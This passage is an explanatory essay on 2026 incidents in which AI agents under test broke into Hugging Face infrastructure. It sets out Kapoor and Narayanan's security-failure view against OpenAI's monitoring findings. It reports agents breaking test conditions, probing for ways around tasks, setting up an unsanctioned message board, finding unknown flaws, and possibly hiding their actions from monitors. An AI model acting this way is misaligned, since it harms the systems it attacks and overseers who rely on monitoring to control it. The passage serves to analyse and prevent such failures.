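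Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that society should treat AI as a "normal technology", read the 2026 incidents differently. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they regard the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security failure. They think OpenAI could have prevented it with known methods of controlling agents, but had not put them in place. They also think spending more on controlling what agents can do will probably achieve more than spending the same amount on *alignment*, or making the models themselves behave as intended. They want the law to hold companies responsible for what their agents do.

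OpenAI's findings give them considerable support. The company had not been running its monitors on the tests involved, and it says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a later experiment, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. However, OpenAI had improved the monitoring system using what it learned from the attack, so the system's success on that attack probably overstates how well it would detect a new one.

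The two explanations differ over what happened before the attack. Deviance can become normal only if there was first a standard to depart from. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on other work it considered riskier, and doesn't appear to have removed monitors from these tests after a run of quiet months. That fits Kapoor and Narayanan's account better. The decisions of June and July look more like the shuttle's history, because staff saw agents break the conditions of a test, found a reason to carry on, and resumed after a partial repair.

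Control and alignment are also harder to separate than a choice between budgets implies. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways around a task, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. Tighter security would limit the damage such a model could do, but the company would still be training it to look for gaps. This matters because some agents set up a new message board in July, and others found previously unknown flaws in September.

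Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic, partly because the misbehaviour was discovered while agents were still bad at hiding their actions and far from causing serious harm. That is somewhat encouraging, but any agents that hid their actions well would be missing from the evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that they had paid too little attention to the dangers of developing and testing models, as opposed to releasing them, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.
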